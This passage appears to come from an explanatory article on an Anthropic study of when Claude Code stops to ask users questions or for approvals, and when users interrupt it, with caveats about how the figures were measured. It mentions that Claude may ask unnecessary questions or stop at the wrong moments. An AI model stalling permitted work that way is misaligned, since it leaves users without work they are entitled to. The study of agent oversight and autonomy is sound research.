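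| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In this study, "clarification" covers Claude's requests for approval, passwords and test results as well as clarifying questions. The 13% of stops for vague requests were clearly clarifying questions. Some of the 35% that offered a choice of approaches were too, but others may have concerned technical details that made no difference to the user.

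The 13% is also a share of stops, so it doesn't measure how often Claude asks when a request is vague. The figure could be the same if Claude guessed silently at most vague requests and asked about a few. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply context or corrections. Claude may have needed to ask for some of that context earlier, but the category also includes corrections of ordinary mistakes.

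Anthropic suggests that Claude's tendency to ask more often on complex tasks shows some awareness of its own uncertainty. The company adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the results. If people use plan mode mainly for complex tasks, its prompt alone could lead Claude to ask more questions on those tasks. The study also didn't measure whether the requests were unclear, and a complex task can have a clear request. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions to check Claude's classifications.

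Users moved from approving actions in advance to correcting them afterwards as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

These figures may no longer describe Claude Code, because Anthropic collected them before auto mode became the default. A later study by Anthropic covers about 400,000 sessions from 235,000 people, but its data end in April 2026, four months before the change. If the nudge in auto mode works as intended, Claude now asks less often than it did before the change.
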